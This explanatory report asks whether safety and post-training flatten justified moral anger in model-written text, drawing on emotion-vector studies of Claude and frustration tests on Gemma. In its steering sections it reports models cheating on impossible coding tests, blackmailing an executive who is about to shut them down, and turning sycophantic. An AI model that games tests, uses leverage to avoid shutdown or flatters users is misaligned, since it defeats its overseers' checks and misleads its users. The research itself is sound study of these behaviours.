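# Does safety training suppress legitimate moral anger and grievance in what AI models write?

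## What counts as moral anger, and how training sets a model's tone

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write and rewrite many letters, complaints, summaries and posts. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then train it to be helpful, polite and unlikely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions. A model that has learned to avoid abuse may also avoid anger, even when it is justified, and may turn an accusation into a friendly enquiry.

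Flattening is the loss of emotional intensity, blame or demand when a model writes, rewrites or summarises a text. Moral anger is anger at a wrong, directed at whoever the angry person holds responsible. A grievance is a claim to have suffered a wrong, whether or not the wording is angry.

### A letter about mould

Suppose a tenant has reported mould in her son's bedroom three times. The landlord did nothing, and the boy is now in hospital, struggling to breathe. She writes:

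> I told you about the mould in March, in June and in September. You knew, and you left my son to breathe it. He is in hospital. I want someone here within 24 hours, and a safe place for us to sleep until the room is fit. I am so angry I can hardly type. You are parasites, and if nobody comes I will find out where you live.

The letter has several parts, and an editor can remove any one of them and leave the rest standing.

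| Part | What the tenant wrote | A rewrite that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong | "I told you about the mould… He is in hospital." | "There is some damp in the bedroom, and my son has been poorly." |
| Who is to blame | "You knew, and you left my son to breathe it." | "Unfortunately the problem has persisted." |
| The demand | "I want someone here within 24 hours, and a safe place for us to sleep…" | "Any advice on next steps would be very welcome." |
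| The intensity | "I am so angry I can hardly type." | "I am a little disappointed." |
| The insult and the threat | "You are parasites… I will find out where you live." | (nothing in its place) |

Losing the bottom row costs her nothing, and probably helps her. Here is a firm letter that drops only that:

> I reported the mould in my son's bedroom in March, June and September. You knew about it and did nothing, and he is now in hospital. I am extremely angry, and I hold you responsible. Please send someone within 24 hours, and find us a safe place to stay until the room is fit to live in.

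And here is a soft one:

> I hope you are well. I wanted to check in about some damp in the bedroom, as my son has been poorly. I know how busy your team must be. Any advice on next steps would be very welcome, and I am sure we can sort this out together.

Both letters are more polite than the original, so a politeness score would rise in either case and wouldn't show which one the tenant got. The soft letter leaves out what the landlord did or failed to do, drops the deadline, and expresses sympathy only for the landlord's staff.

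The deadline also had a legal basis. Under the British government's guidance for tenants, *Awaab's Law*, a social landlord in England has 24 hours to make an emergency hazard safe, which can include very serious damp or mould. For a significant but less urgent mould problem, the landlord has ten working days to investigate and five more to make the home safe. A landlord who cannot meet the deadline must offer the household somewhere else to stay. Asking for "any advice on next steps" gives up the demand that the landlord meet these duties.

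Writers sometimes want a calmer version of what they wrote in anger. In Nearly Legal's *Awaab Ishak* (2022), a housing-law blogger looked back at an earlier post about a child's death from mould, "written quickly and angrily", and stood by everything in it but winced at the writing. An edit that fixed the prose and kept the accusation would have suited that blogger.

### Moral anger and its neighbours

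Lindebaum and Geddes (2015), in *The place and role of (moral) anger in organizational behavior studies*, gave a stricter definition with four parts. Moral anger is an aroused emotional state, it comes from an immediate sense that somebody has broken a moral standard, the breach affects others more than oneself, and the anger prompts an attempt to put things right, even at serious personal risk. In their examples, a driver feels personal anger after losing a parking space to someone who saw the driver's indicator flashing. Two airline passengers felt moral anger when they saw cabin crew wrongly accuse an elderly woman of pushing a crew member, and they spoke up for her even though the crew threatened them with the police.

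The "others more than oneself" condition is too strict for complaints, because the people who write them are usually the people who suffered the wrong. It would exclude a tenant whose own lungs were damaged by the mould. Even the mother's anger may not qualify, because Lindebaum and Geddes separate moral anger from "empathic anger", which responds to harm to a loved one rather than to a broken standard. Osler (2023), in *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet*, cites a more useful example from the philosopher Myisha Cherry, in which a worker who believes that an employer fired them because of their race is morally angry despite being the victim. Under this broader usage, the tenant's anger would also count as moral.

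Lindebaum and Geddes set a strict requirement for moral anger: the feeling must lead to expression or action. On their account, a rewrite that deletes the demand removes something essential to the anger, even if it keeps all the strong adjectives.

Osler also distinguishes anger at an offender from indignation, which is directed at the offence and may name no culprit. A rewrite can turn anger into indignation. "No child should have to live with mould" is moral and heated, but the landlord can read it without feeling accused. A measure that counted only emotional words would miss this change.

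Irritability differs from moral anger because it requires no wrong or wrongdoer, so training a model to be less irritable doesn't suppress a grievance. Gröndal, Ask and Winblad (2023), in *The distinction between irritability and anger and their associations with impulsivity*, describe irritability as a lowered threshold for reacting with anger, often tied to poor sleep, pain or low blood sugar, and sometimes with no identifiable trigger. They gave questionnaires to 471 people and found that a statistical model treating irritability and anger as separate factors fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. The test was exploratory, and the two still overlapped (irritability had a correlation of about 0.46 with a general disposition to anger).

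Hostility and aggression involve a wish or an attempt to hurt, so the tenant's threat qualifies but her accusation does not. Human institutions also confuse anger with aggression. Lindebaum and Geddes point to posters in Britain's National Health Service that warned patients against "verbally abusing" staff. They argue that the service did not always distinguish verbal abuse from verbal anger, so a frightened relative who complained about poor care could face sanctions for abuse.

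Toxicity is a label from research datasets, and roughly means how rude, disrespectful or hostile raters find a text. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) treats it as harmful, offensive or inappropriate content, usually at the level of individual words, and measures it with Perspective API, a commercial detector that gives each text a score from 0 to 1. A detector of this kind would probably score "parasites" higher than "You knew, and you left my son to breathe it", even though the second is a much more serious thing to write to a landlord. So whether toxicity falls or stays steady after training, it is weak evidence of whether moral anger remains.

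### Legitimate anger

Moral anger can be mistaken. Osler describes someone who is indignant at a stranger for not wearing a face mask, unaware that the stranger cannot wear one for medical reasons. Philosophers disagree about how much anger is worth keeping even when the angry person has the facts right, but in an ordinary complaint, the anger's legitimacy depends on whether there was a real wrong and whether the anger is directed at the right target and in proportion.

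The death behind *Awaab's Law* clearly meets the test of a real wrong. Awaab Ishak was two when he died in December 2020, after prolonged exposure to mould in a housing association flat in Rochdale. The coroner's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Kearsley, 2022) records that the association learned of the mould in 2017 and told his father to "paint over it". An inspection in July 2020 confirmed mould in the kitchen and bathroom, but nobody had treated it by the time Awaab died five months later.

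His case also shows why the target matters. Kearsley found that professionals had put too much weight on "family lifestyle" as a cause of the mould, when the family had only been doing ordinary things like cooking, washing, bathing and drying clothes. When a letter takes blame off a landlord, that blame tends to fall on somebody with less power to object.

Some toning down just makes a complaint more accurate, though. According to the government guidance, the parents told their landlord about the mould "many times over 3 years", but Kearsley's account includes no further complaint to the landlord between the 2017 report and July 2020. An assistant that questioned "many times" in a letter about this case would be checking a fact, and the charge would still be damning without the phrase. The invented tenant's fury is proportionate to a child being in hospital, but nothing justifies her threat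 to track down the staff at home.

### How a model becomes an assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. A base model has no settled tone, so if it is given the opening of a furious letter, it will probably continue furiously, as such letters usually do.

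Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example conversations, and it learns to write similar replies, one word at a time. This can change the model's tone simply because, if the example replies are calm, the model learns to reply calmly.

The next stage, preference optimisation, uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how good people would find it. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the compared pairs of answers. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style. His example is a user panicking about a presentation. A blunt reply tells the user to practise and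 stop overthinking, while a warmer one begins by acknowledging the stress. RLHF produces the warm and engaging manner that people now expect of chatbots.

Most RLHF set-ups include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model's output drifts too far from that of a reference model. Lambert notes that the reference is most often the fine-tuned model, so the penalty would preserve whatever calm the fine-tuning had already added, rather than the emotional range of the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage without a KL penalty in Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

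Do preference judgements actually penalise anger? They could do so without anyone intending it, because a label records which answer won and not why. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives an example with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Researchers had the model Gemma judge answers under a set of written principles that discourage sycophancy, and the reward model they fitted to those judgements still rewarded it. (With two other models as judges the effect was near zero or reversed.)

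The evidence on negative emotion itself is mixed. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports higher reward scores for positive words than for negative ones, but that is expected because the prompt asked for the "greatest thing ever". *Position* (2025) is more worrying, though it concerns images. It reports that reward models marked down sad, angry or frightened faces even when the prompt had asked for those emotions. In contrast to both, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no correlation between winning a comparison and an answer's sentiment (about 0.02) or politeness markers (about −0.01). Those are simple linear correlations across all sorts of prompts, so they could miss a penalty confined to angry letters, but they still count against the idea that raters reward niceness everywhere.

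Harmlessness training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful, abusive or dangerous output. Developers can put its data into fine-tuning, preference optimisation or both. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses harmful and benign prompts, each with several sampled answers and a refusal that the researchers forced with a special instruction. They also mixed in general instructions, because the safety data pair short task requests almost always with refusals. Nothing in this method specifically targets anger. If it flattens the tenant's letter, it does so as a side effect, perhaps because furious letters resemble abusive ones.

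Tone can change again after training ends. A company that deploys a model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and it could easily include "keep a professional tone". A moderation classifier, a program that scores text for toxicity or rule-breaking, may block a draft containing "parasites". The tenant may also have asked for something more polite. Any of these could produce the same soft letter even if training had not suppressed moral anger in the model's writing.

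### What would show that safety training is the cause

The test would be to give a model the same letter before and after training and measure moral anger itself. Li and colleagues came close to this design, but they measured toxicity instead. They tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, before training, after fine-tuning, and after preference optimisation on a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Toxicity rose slightly after fine-tuning and fell slightly after preference optimisation, and the net change was probably within the margin of error. One reason was that 5.7% of the preferred answers themselves scored as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. A study of the tenant's letter would have to score separately whether the letter still presents the landlord as the one who failed to act, whether it keeps the demand and its deadline,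 how intense the anger is, and whether the insult has gone.

Comparing chatbots only with people, or with one another, can lead researchers to blame post-training for a tone that the base model already had. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how it would feel to win or lose small sums. Eight of nine post-trained models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rate the two about equally. A base model showed the same asymmetry, so post-training that rewards cheerfulness is unlikely to be the whole cause. They call this result preliminary because they tested only one base model.

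Base models are hard to test because they do not reliably answer prompts. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) addresses this by having both the base model and its post-trained version continue a reply that has already been started, sometimes from a neutral opening and sometimes from the point where emotional language first appeared. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) instead gives the base model three worked examples first, once with their lists and bold type and once without, since examples convey format as well as content. The choice of examples would matter even more for angry letters, because three courteous ones could make a base model's letters less angry even without post-training.

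A before-and-after difference would still only suggest that post-training as a whole was responsible. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) points out that comparing a base model with a finished one combines the effects of all the stages, so it cannot show which stage caused a change. Researchers can now compare individual stages because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the model after every stage, along with the data for each.

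In Olmo 3, most of the drop in unsafe answers came surprisingly early, during supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks how often the 7-billion-parameter versions gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. In the branch trained for ordinary chat, the rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after DPO, then fell to 3.9% after the final stage. If flattening in Olmo 3 appeared mainly at the DPO stage, a preference for warm, agreeable style would be a more likely cause than harmlessness training. Flattening at the fine-tuning stage would be harder to interpret, because that stage teaches format, manner and refusal all at once.

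The order of training stages is a further complication, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore compares models trained along five paths, leaving out or reordering stages. For anger, the cleanest test would compare two copies of one model that differ only in whether their training included the harmlessness data.

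Even a clean result of that kind would not show what exactly had changed. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what six base models and their post-trained versions represent internally with the answers they give. The models often answered badly when asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although simple classifiers could read the correct answer from their internal states. Post-training made these answers worse on average, but on negated statements it corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. Neither task involves emotion, but a model that writes the soft letter may likewise still represent the tenant's fury internally. Its output alone cannot show whether it does.

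## Claude Sonnet 4.5: emotion representations before and after post-training

Anthropic has both the base and post-trained versions of Claude, so it can compare the activity inside them as well as their output. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) made this comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found that post-training moved the assistant's replies towards sadness and restraint. Outrage and indignation fell, though by less than cheerfulness did.

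### Finding an emotion inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers at each token. An emotion vector is a direction in that internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, including "angry", "outraged" and "indignant", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels each emotion. The model wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about anger had to convey it through what the character did, said and thought.

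The researchers then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activity about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They averaged the activity over each story from the 50th token on, since the emotion should be clear by then. The vector for "outraged" is the average over all the outraged stories minus the average over all 171 emotions. They also removed the main patterns that appeared when the model read emotionless dialogues, since those patterns probably reflect something other than emotion.

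The researchers measured how strongly an emotion was present at a point in a conversation by taking the cosine similarity between the emotion's vector and the model's activity there. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The average readings before and after post-training all lie within 0.05 of zero, so the differences between them matter more than their absolute size.

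*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that these vectors track emotions rather than just the vocabulary of emotional stories. It reports that static word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every context, can also identify the emotion in stories of this kind, even when the stories never name it. One of Anthropic's tests is harder to explain by vocabulary alone. In it, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. The two versions sound equally cheerful and differ only in the dose, which is 1,000 mg in one and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other, but the "terrified" reading just before the reply was higher for the larger dose.

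The before-and-after comparison also used readings from the colon after "Assistant", immediately before the reply. On eight test prompts, readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with readings over the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. A reading at the colon therefore predicts the assistant's tone and is a poor measure of the user's anger.

### Less outrage and less cheer

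The researchers gave both models the same prompts. Some were neutral questions. Others were emotionally charged or awkward for an AI assistant, such as a message from a user who has stopped talking to most people because the chatbot understands them better, or a question about how Claude feels about being discontinued. Here are some of the average readings that Sofroniew and colleagues published:

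| Emotion | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.0136 | 0.0267 | +0.0403 |
| Sad | −0.0019 | 0.0246 | +0.0264 |
| Hurt | −0.0034 | 0.0204 | +0.0238 |
| Thankful | 0.0198 | 0.0386 | +0.0188 |
| Grief-stricken | 0.0028 | 0.0172 | +0.0143 |
| Hopeful | 0.0121 | 0.0190 | +0.0069 |
| Angry | −0.0166 | −0.0159 | +0.0007 |
| Outraged | −0.0086 | −0.0164 | −0.0078 |
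| Optimistic | 0.0121 | 0.0034 | −0.0087 |
| Indignant | −0.0036 | −0.0142 | −0.0106 |
| Defiant | 0.0093 | −0.0070 | −0.0163 |
| Cheerful | 0.0143 | −0.0100 | −0.0242 |
| Spiteful | −0.0055 | −0.0359 | −0.0304 |

"Reflective", "gloomy" and "vulnerable" also rose sharply, and "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "obstinate" were among the largest falls. "Optimistic" fell too, and "cheerful" fell more than twice as far as "indignant", so post-training did not simply make Claude optimistic. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the 171 emotions into ten clusters. Averaging their published changes by cluster gives a fall of about 0.016 for the 20 words of "Exuberant Joy" and about 0.010 for the 25 words of "Hostile Anger", while grief rose.

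The researchers describe an overall shift towards lower valence and lower arousal, meaning less pleasant and less activated emotions. This is a fair summary, but "serene", "peaceful" and "grateful" also rose, as did "anxious" and "tense". Somebody who is sad, thankful and a little hopeful, but not indignant, might well write the soft version of the tenant's letter about the mouldy bedroom. The readings are evidence against post-training having made the model more cheerful, but they are compatible with it having softened anger into sorrow, so that "you left my son to breathe it" becomes "this has been a very hard time for us".

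After post-training, 22 of the 25 words in the anger cluster fell, while "angry", "frustrated" and "grumpy" rose slightly. "Outraged" and "indignant", the words closest to moral anger, started higher than "angry" and fell to roughly the same level. "Angry" was already low in the base model, so its small change doesn't show that moral anger was unaffected.

Post-training also lowered moral anger about as much as plain hostility. "Hostile" fell by 0.0082 and "hateful" by 0.0073, while "outraged" fell about as far and "indignant" slightly further. Words for the wish to hurt fell much more, with "spiteful", "vindictive" and "vengeful" dropping two to four times as far as "outraged". That would suit an edit meant to remove the threat from the tenant's letter, but the drop in "defiant" is less welcome because protest usually needs some defiance. The published averages have no margins of error,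 however, so a gap of a few thousandths between two words is weak evidence of a real difference.

Post-training shifted the emotion representations in nearly the same way on neutral and charged prompts. Across the 171 emotions, the changes on the two sets correlated at 0.90, though they were somewhat larger on the charged prompts. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the assistant's general manner rather than taught it a special reaction to heated situations. This makes deliberate suppression of justified anger look unlikely, but it also means that a message about a serious wrong gets much the same adjustment as a neutral question.

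The models' replies are consistent with the emotion readings. The base model told the isolated user "I'm honored by your trust" before raising a concern, while the post-trained model mentioned "warning signs I can't ignore". When asked about being discontinued, the base model wrote that it "would accept that decision", while the post-trained model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". In that example, post-training made the assistant more willing to express a negative view of its own treatment, although it did so wistfully and blamed nobody.

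In the same exchange, the base model introduced itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic. It had evidently already learned how such an assistant talks, so the comparison starts from a fairly polite character rather than the full range of human letter-writing. Any calm the base model had learned with that character would not show up as an effect of post-training.

Comparing only the first and last versions also cannot show that harmlessness training caused the change. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training pushed the assistant away from "both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility". If they are right, the change came partly from an effort to stop the model flattering people, which would explain why joy fell so far.

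### Anger on behalf of other people

Another Anthropic experiment is more closely related to moral anger. The researchers generated dialogues in which a speaker has reason to feel one emotion but displays another, such as an employee who is passed over for promotion a third time and calmly praises the colleague who got it. They used these dialogues to derive "emotion deflection" vectors, which activate when a situation implies an emotion that the speaker does not express. The anger deflection vector activates when people say "I am not angry" despite having good reason to be.

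Eight further prompts described injustice to other people. In one, a hospital has destroyed the career of a nurse who reported patient abuse. In another, an inspector took bribes to approve a building that collapsed and killed 47 people. The post-trained model did not suppress its negative response to these prompts, and the anger deflection vector stayed inactive. When users attacked the AI itself, calling it useless or stupid, the model answered calmly, and the deflection vector became active while the ordinary anger vector did not.

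This resembles Lindebaum and Geddes's distinction between anger over one's own injuries and anger over wrongs to others. Claude's calm when insulted is not evidence that it would be calm about the nurse. But "negative" could describe a sorrowful reply as well as an indignant one. The researchers also reported no matching test of the base model, so we don't know whether post-training had already weakened the response.

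The researchers concluded that deflection vectors represent the act of not showing an emotion, so it would be wrong to read them as a sign of hidden rage. When the researchers artificially strengthened these vectors, fictional speakers tended to deny or sidestep their feelings, and the model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario changed little.

The ordinary "angry" vector was active in some refusals. One occurred during training, when the model declined to help design features "intended to exploit children's brain development". In another, a user wanted to keep young, low-income players spending on a mobile game with gambling-like mechanics. The vector was active while the model reasoned about the harms, weaker in the refusal, and much weaker by the time it offered other help. This pattern has the main elements of moral anger, a wrong to vulnerable people and an action against it, though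 the wording was mild, such as "This is a concerning request." The researchers chose both transcripts for their high readings, so the examples do not show how often refusals involve anger. The researchers also did not test whether the vector caused these refusals.

Some of the model's response to wrongdoing seems to come from the base model. Sofroniew and colleagues had both versions choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess players have. Helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 1155 in the base model and 583 after post-training, a much stronger aversion. Yet the "hostile" reading on that activity barely changed, from 0.025 to 0.021. (It may partly describe the fraudster, and not a reaction to the fraud.)

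The stories also show more simply that post-training did not remove the model's ability to voice a grievance when someone asks for an angry character, because the finished model wrote them. In one of the published samples for "angry", the narrator has asked a neighbour three times to trim a tree. The neighbour agreed each time but did nothing, and the tree is now lying across the narrator's roof. The narrator starts looking for a lawyer's number. The story closely resembles the tenant's complaint, with repeated warnings, a culprit and a next step.

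Asking for a letter is different because the model could respond to the tenant's anger instead of expressing it. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The vector for the other speaker's anger was closest to the vectors for the current speaker being "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". When they strengthened it while the model answered "Hi, Claude", the reply included "I apologize for the inconvenience". With this vector active, an assistant might well fill the tenant's letter with apologies. This is a guess, since the researchers did not ask the model to write complaints for anyone.

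### What happens when researchers turn anger or calm up

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion vectors affect the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs. On prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, adding "angry" made replies harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy. Adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" made replies more sycophantic, and subtracting any of these vectors made them harsher.

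One prompt came from a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained coincidence and suggested a test. With "loving" added, it referred to the user's "gift". With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and demanded in capital letters that they see a psychiatrist.

Harshness here means needless criticism of the user, so the result does not show that anger would worsen a tenant's complaint to her landlord. The effect of calm on sycophancy could help the tenant, because a model reluctant to contradict her might keep her accusation as she wrote it. Such a model would also be less likely to question a mistaken grievance.

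Anthropic's coding tests give developers a stronger reason to want a calm model. Researchers gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, though it could cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only on the test cases. It cheated about 65% of the time when they strongly subtracted its "calm" representation and about 10% when they strongly added it. These figures come from the two ends of the steering range, so the difference between them isn't the gain from calming an unsteered model. On one task, which required summing a list of numbers impossibly fast, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time.

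Anger had a less regular effect in the blackmail scenario, where a model learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which threw away its leverage. The test used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one too often recognized the scenario as a test. A company that saw these results could reasonably discourage anger in an assistant that acts on its own, for safety reasons that have nothing to do with whether a tenant's anger is justified.

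Steering can also change behaviour without changing the tone of the text. Adding the "desperate" vector raised cheating on the coding tasks from about 5% to about 70% across the steering range, and sometimes the model's written reasoning still read as composed and methodical. Subtracting "calm" also produced cheating, but with outbursts in capitals. So the mismatch Laubrock found between what models represent and what they write can occur with emotions too.

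Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression might only teach it to mask what it represents, and that such masking could spread into other kinds of deception. The steering results make this plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training a model that way.

Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and the findings do not depend on it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds partial support for the description, but points out that the representations do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals and people.

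### Does it hold for other models?

The before-and-after comparison covers one model, which newer models have since overtaken, and Anthropic both built the model and ran the study. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without Anthropic's base model. The prompts are a bigger limitation for this question, because they covered the assistant's own situation and its dealings with users, and the readings predicted its tone when speaking as itself. A drop in "indignant" on those prompts is only indirect evidence about how the model would write a letter in someone else's voice.

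Outside researchers can check parts of the method on open models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. He checked 300 of them by hand and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. The main axis among the emotion vectors correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is at 0.72 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second axis matched ratings of arousal about as well as in Claude, but only with the full list of emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell did not count that result as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found the pleasantness axis in two more open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83.

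So emotion vectors are not unique to Claude, and a model can have them without any assistant training. The change in Claude's tone is a separate question. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and found that the arrangement of the emotions relative to one another hardly changed. That supports an assumption Anthropic's researchers had to make, that a vector means the same thing before and after post-training.

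The emotional shifts differed among the three Gemma models, though. The changes at 2 and 9 billion parameters correlated at 0.54, but those at 27 billion correlated with the smaller models' at only 0.17 and 0.23. All were at most weakly related to the changes in Claude. Hollowell's test differed from Anthropic's in that he used neutral dialogues and took his readings at a different point in the text. He also found that much of the similarity between base and post-trained readings came from the models' average activity across dialogues. When he subtracted that average, the correlation between the two versions of the 9-billion-parameter model dropped from above 0.99 to −0.12. The same problem might have inflated the 0.90 correlation in Claude, although Anthropic's vectors, unlike those in this Gemma test, had the patterns of neutral text removed.

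Despite those differences, the Gemma results make it hard to treat Claude's gloomier manner as the usual effect of post-training. In the largest Gemma model, the ten emotions that rose most included "resigned" and "docile", which would fit a theory of suppressed protest, but they also included "mad". "Sympathetic" and "reflective" were among the ten that fell most. In Claude, "mad" fell, while "sympathetic" and "reflective" rose.

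## Provoking models: frustration tests and irritability questionnaires

Researchers can also test whether training calms a model by provoking it before and after training and comparing what it writes. In March 2026, *Gemma Needs Help* tested three open model families this way. Post-training lowered expressed frustration in Olmo and Alibaba's Qwen but raised it in Google's Gemma. In another study, psychiatric researchers gave irritability questionnaires to four finished chatbots and, on much weaker evidence, credited safety guardrails with keeping two of them calm.

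### Telling a model that it is wrong

The Gemma researchers gave each model a task and then rejected every answer. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, such as reaching 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without passing through 150, though the researchers told the model that a solution existed. Others were questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or simple ones like "What is the capital of France?" The user then replied "No, that's not right. Try again", or something similar, between two and seven times. Some versions used insults, disappointment or sarcasm instead.

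Claude Sonnet 4 judged each reply by finding its most negative quote and rating it from 0 to 10. An apology for repeated failure gets 1 or 2, "I give up" gets 3 or 4, and a score of 5 or more counts as high frustration. Gemma 3 27B reached that level in 35% of its replies on average, and in more than 70% by the eighth round of the longest conversations. Its replies included the phrase "one final, utterly desperate attempt", and the worst filled the page with sad faces. Google's Gemini models were also harshly self-critical, though more coherent. Every model from another developer showed high frustration in less than 1% of its replies.

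Gemma's frustration depended more on the user rejecting its answers than on failing to solve the impossible puzzles. When the user just replied "Okay" or "Go on", its average frustration score stayed at about 1.7. Hiding Gemma's earlier replies from it also reduced its frustration a great deal, so part of the escalation came from Gemma continuing the tone of those replies.

Gemma mostly blamed itself, even when its answer had presumably been right. After the user kept rejecting its answer to "Who wrote Romeo and Juliet?", it wrote that it was "incredibly frustrated with myself for the repeated errors". The soft version of the tenant's letter loses both the intensity and the blame, whereas Gemma's response was intense but blamed the wrong party. A high frustration score therefore doesn't show that a model can maintain a grievance.

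### The same transcripts, before and after post-training

The researchers compared base models with post-trained ones by having both continue the openings of 20 highly frustrated Gemma replies, ten about puzzles and ten about text questions. They took both neutral and emotional openings from the puzzle replies, but only emotional ones from the text replies. Claude paraphrased the openings so that the other models would not simply pick up Gemma's style. Base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo, all with around 30 billion parameters, then wrote 50 continuations of each opening.

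The base models were fairly similar, and none averaged above 1.5 for frustration on the puzzles. On text questions, base Olmo showed the most frustration, with 14% of its continuations scoring 5 or more, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. Post-training made the models differ more. From the neutral puzzle openings, 6% of post-trained Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for post-trained Qwen and Olmo.

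The comparison used only twenty transcripts, all from conversations in which post-trained Gemma had already expressed frustration. That may exaggerate how much more frustration it expresses than its base model. It doesn't explain why post-trained Qwen and Olmo expressed less frustration than their base models, since the base and post-trained versions continued the same text. So post-training can either increase or decrease expressed frustration.

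The researchers could not isolate the cause because they had no access to Gemma's training details or to versions of the model from between training stages. A reader of the blog version of *Gemma Needs Help* wondered whether Google had trained its models so strongly to please users that they become distressed when they can't. This would fit the harmless effect of "Okay", but it is only a guess. To study the opposite effect, the researchers suggest using Olmo, whose training stages are public.

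The direction can differ even between models from the same developer. Dhoot and Shah, in *failing to ragebait the new gemma* (2026), repeated the rejections on Gemma 4 and found far less frustration than in Gemma 3. When they replaced the model's first six replies with frustrated ones, the replies that followed became calm again. They don't know what Google changed. Gemma 4's visible replies still grew more frustrated over the conversation while its written reasoning stayed analytical, whereas in Claude Sonnet 4.6 frustration rose in both. The margins of error were wide, but this is another reason not to treat a model's tone as a direct view of what is happening inside it.

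### Training Gemma to stay calm

The Gemma researchers also tried to reduce the model's frustration. They collected calm replies by adding reassurance to the puzzle prompts, kept only conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1, and then removed the reassurance. They paired 280 of these replies with frustrated replies to the same puzzles and trained Gemma on the pairs with DPO. High-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%.

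The fix worked on text questions too, even though every training pair was about a number puzzle. This matters for angry letters, because it means that a small amount of preference data can change a model's emotional manner well outside the subject of that data. A developer could soften the tenant's letter without ever showing the model a complaint. (Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies failed, perhaps because it made Gemma wordier and left more room for emotional remarks.)

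Gemma's scores on tests of maths, science, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall. But it still couldn't reliably recover from a breakdown. When the researchers had it continue a reply that was already close to collapse, 38% of its continuations were highly frustrated, about the same as for the base model.

The training seems to have changed more than the model's wording. Training only the last 20 of Gemma's 62 layers did little, while training a few middle layers worked nearly as well as training all 62. The researchers also tracked about 1,200 emotion words in the predictions forming in the middle layers. During one long puzzle conversation, anger and then sadness were high in the original Gemma, and both stayed low in the calmer version. This is some evidence against the masking that Anthropic warned about, at least in this model. The training was meant to reduce frustration,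 but it also lowered anger.

The preferred replies were calm in an oddly apologetic way. One, which the judge scored 0, began "You are absolutely right to challenge me again!" and continued "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." The answer in that case really was wrong, but a model that learns to reply this way might also apologise when it is right. None of the benchmarks tested whether the calmer Gemma would defend a correct answer against a user who kept rejecting it.

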